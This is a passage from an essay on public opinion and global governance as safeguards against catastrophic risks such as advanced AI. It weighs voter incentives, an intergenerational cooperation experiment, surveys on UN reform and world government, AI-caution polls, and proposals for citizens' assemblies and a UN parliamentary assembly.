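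After a hurricane, voters can still hold the government to account. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that criticism after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims, and that this was one reason the government turned towards relief. The public drew an incomplete lesson from those disasters, but human extinction would leave no voters to draw any lesson or punish a government for failing to prevent it.

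Success would be almost as hard to notice. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. Even without it, the chance of a catastrophe during a four-year term is only 0.8%. A government would therefore nearly always reach the next election without a catastrophe whether or not it paid for the safeguard, but it would have spent more if it had. Near misses could teach voters about the risk, but only if voters hear about them. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false, but the public did not learn of this until the 1990s.

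### A vote on behalf of the next generation

People may be more generous to their successors than election results suggest. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this with a game in which five players form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units. Each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for five new players. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another follows. Greedy players lose nothing, because the people they harm come later and cannot retaliate.

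In 20 games without a vote, 68% of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Even so, only 4 of the 18 games that reached a second generation still had a pool to pass on, and no pool survived to the fourth. In 20 other games, the players voted and each received the median of the five proposals, and all 20 pools survived in every generation.

A simplified calculation shows why the vote made such a difference. If 68% of people cooperate and one greedy player can exhaust a pool, all five players would cooperate in only about 15% of groups (0.68⁵). A median vote needs only three cooperators, and 81% of groups would have at least three. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88%, perhaps because players no longer feared that somebody else would make their sacrifice useless. With that share, almost 99% of groups would have a cooperative majority.

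The vote had to bind everyone to protect the pool. In another version of the game, a vote among three players bound only those three, while the other two took what they liked without knowing the result. If the three take 10 units each, the other two can exhaust the pool by taking 20 units and 1 unit. Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games by resampling the decisions their players had made. After 15 generations, 84% of pools survived when the vote bound everyone and 1.5% when it bound only three players. The researchers compared the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol.

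Pools were also less likely to survive when players had to give up more. Each 10-unit reduction in the amount that a generation could safely take lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. Even with these lower limits, voting worked far better than having no rule.

The game is good evidence that many people will sacrifice for strangers who come after them if they know that others must do the same, but it is much weaker evidence about states. The players had equal votes, knew exactly how much was safe to take and risked only small sums. Governments disagree about how dangerous a technology is and differ enormously in power. Most importantly, the experimenters imposed the vote, so no player had to decide whether to submit to it. The full vote resembles a world authority that already exists, and the partial vote resembles a treaty that important countries have refused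 to join. The experiment doesn't show how players could get from the partial vote to the full one.

Hauser and colleagues also found that, among 128 countries, more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after accounting for income, inequality and several other factors. This fits their argument, but countries differ in many other ways that such a comparison can't account for.

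### How support changes with the design

Several surveys have asked people directly about stronger global institutions. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary UNs that differed on nine points, including voting rules, vetoes, enforcement and funding. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature added to or subtracted from a design's appeal.

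According to Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, an account by the same researchers, respondents favoured binding decisions on important economic and environmental matters as well as on security. The least popular option in all six countries was a UN whose decisions bound only the members that accepted them, which is close to how most treaties work.

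Support for the UN veto was higher in countries that hold one. Democracy Without Borders' *International survey* (2022) reports that people in China, Russia and the United States on average wanted their governments to keep the veto, while support was significantly lower in the other three countries. Both groups favored giving vetoes to other important states. But more vetoes would make it harder for the UN to enforce the binding decisions that the same respondents wanted, so the public can contradict itself, much as in the discursive dilemma.

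Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They randomly assigned each person to one description of a world government. The basic version gave no details. Others described a democratic government, with elections or other ways for citizens to take part, or one that handled only global issues and left everything else to national governments.

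| World government described as | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues such as Covid-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to climate change, poverty, peace and similar issues | 69% | 72% |
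| Democratic and limited to issues such as Covid-19 | 72% | 74% |

Adding a few words about elections or a limited mandate therefore raised support by about 20 percentage points, with each country weighted equally. The questions that mentioned Covid-19 are not quite comparable with the rest, because Ghassim and Pauli asked them in only ten countries, not including the United States.

Americans were the exception, with majorities opposing every version. Opposition ranged from 55% against the democratic version limited to climate change, poverty and peace to 70% against the unspecified one. In the other countries, support for the limited democratic version was lowest in Russia (56%) and Argentina (58%), and it reached 75% or more in seven countries, including Egypt, South Korea and Hungary. Almost a third of the American sample skipped the question, compared with 1% or fewer in every other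 country except Britain, where respondents could choose "don't know".

The results are evidence against the assumption that the world's public would never accept a common authority, but they don't show that people would accept the one Bostrom's argument calls for. None of the descriptions mentioned surveillance, taxes or what would happen to a country that disobeyed. The scale had no neutral point, and 28 of the 69 percentage points of support for the democratic version with the broader list of issues came from people who only "somewhat" supported it.

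Wording also has a large effect. Ghassim and Pauli note that other surveys have found American majorities for "global democracy" and for a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global challenges. *Who on earth wants global democracy*, Ghassim's doctoral thesis, describes the first as an elected world parliament and government. An American politician could therefore cite polls to argue for or against much the same institution.

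### Strong opinions and weak priorities

In polls, large majorities of Americans favor caution on AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. Of those polled, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Both polls predate the attack on Hugging Face and the training pauses of 2026.

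These answers are clearer evidence of support for domestic rules than for common control with China, because someone can want slower development and still expect a rival to cheat. Respondents also didn't have to weigh AI safety against other things they wanted from a government, as voters do in an election.

The campaign for a nuclear freeze shows that voters can support a policy and still elect a candidate who opposes it. In 1982 voters in nine of the ten American states that held a referendum on a freeze endorsed a mutual halt to building nuclear weapons. Two years later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Voters had not necessarily changed their minds, since the economy was growing and a presidential election also depends on many other issues. The movement may still have influenced policy. Reagan softened his language towards the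 Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles.

Support can also fall once opponents start campaigning. Polls in late 2004 showed that most French voters favoured a proposed constitution for the European Union, but 55% voted against it the following May. People who answer a survey about world government have seldom heard a politician describe it as rule by foreigners. Such attacks may have limited effect, however. In Ghassim's 2021 survey of more than 32,000 people in ten countries, criticism from governments and protesters only modestly reduced support for the UN, the World Bank and the WHO. Statements and reforms by the organisations did not raise support, but they generally offset the criticism. All three are familiar, though, and a new body with greater powers would probably have less goodwill to draw on.

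Voters who support a safeguard in principle may still reject it when it costs money. Voters in Washington state rejected proposals to charge polluters for carbon emissions in 2016 and again in 2018. The legislature then passed a different system, and in 2024 about 62% of voters refused to repeal it. By then it was paying for projects that voters could see, so people may defend a costly safeguard once it exists even if they would not have voted to create it. Support can also persist when people are told about the cost. When researchers described a global climate scheme that would cost rich countries money, about six in ten respondents in the United States and four Western European countries still preferred a political programme that included it.

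Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, another survey of around 42,000 people in 17 countries, found that most did not regard global governance as highly undemocratic. People may like the idea of an elected world body but see no pressing reason to demand one, so a politician who ignored the idea would lose few votes.

### Where public opinion has least power

Support for world government tended to be higher in populous, poor, weak and unfree countries. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people there may hope for more influence or more rights, while people in rich and powerful countries may fear losing their advantages. Nobody can separate these explanations with confidence, because the study covers only 17 countries and wealth, freedom and power are closely connected.

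This pattern makes it hard to treat the worldwide figures as a mandate. China and India contain about two-thirds of the combined population of the 17 countries, so the population-weighted results depend largely on roughly 2,300 online survey respondents there. About 42% of the combined population lives in China, Egypt, Russia and Turkey, which the American organisation Freedom House rates "not free". Citizens of these four countries may answer political questions cautiously. Even if they answer sincerely, they have little or no power to replace a government that disagrees with them.

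Of the three great powers that Sears thought had to agree, only the United States holds competitive elections for its national leadership, and its public is the most hostile to the idea. A treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, where every state has two votes whatever its population. Leaders in China and Russia can accept or reject an agreement with less regard for public opinion. This makes ratification easier, but it gives foreign governments less assurance that anyone at home would object if the leader broke the agreement.

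Public pressure could also slow one country but not its rival. American voters might hear about every dangerous test by an American company and press for a pause, while Chinese citizens could not learn of similar tests or protest against them. American opponents of limits would then have a stronger argument. Verification would help with this problem too, because voters could see whether a rival was accepting the same limits.

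### Citizens' assemblies and a world parliament

In 2021 organisers tested a global version of the kind of citizens' assembly that Cremer and Kemp recommend. The Global Assembly chose 100 people by lottery from around the world to discuss the climate crisis online, and presented their declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The experiment showed that such a group could work across languages and time zones and agree on a text. Governments had no duty to respond to the declaration, and it had no visible effect on the agreement they reached there.

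National citizens' assemblies have achieved more where somebody promised to act on their advice. An Irish assembly recommended in 2017 that the country end its constitutional ban on most abortions. Parliament put a constitutional change to a binding referendum, and 66% of voters approved it in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but then rejected some and weakened others.

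*Global Participatory Democracy through a UN World Citizens' Initiative?* (Murphy and Organ, 2023) examines another route, by which people could petition the UN to take up a subject. The European Union already has a similar procedure. If a million citizens from enough member states sign a proposal, the European Commission has to consider it and reply, though it need not propose a law. A UN petition could put a neglected technological danger on the agenda, but states would still control what happened next.

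A UN parliamentary assembly would be more permanent, though none exists so far. Democracy Without Borders has campaigned for one for more than 15 years. Under its plan, described in WFM Canada's *International Poll*, national governments would keep their chamber and elected parliamentarians would sit in a second. WFM Canada, which favours world federation, also reports that a YouGov survey and an earlier study from 2020 found broad support for binding global decisions over purely voluntary agreements.

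Campaigners for a UN assembly often cite the European Parliament as a precedent for a body that could begin as advisory and gain powers later. The European Parliament began in 1952 as an assembly of national parliamentarians with very limited powers, held its first direct elections in 1979 and now shares in making most EU law. But as its powers grew, turnout fell from 62% in 1979 to 43% in 2014, before recovering to about 51% in 2019 and 2024.

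Choosing the members would be harder. In the survey on UN reform, people preferred a chamber of directly elected representatives to one of national parliamentarians. If seats were allocated by population, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would get around 120 of 700. Its government does not allow competitive national elections, so it would probably choose those members itself. Excluding China's members would leave out one of the states whose cooperation matters most. Giving every country the same number of seats would reduce China's share, but a voter in a small state would then count for hundreds of times as much as one in India.
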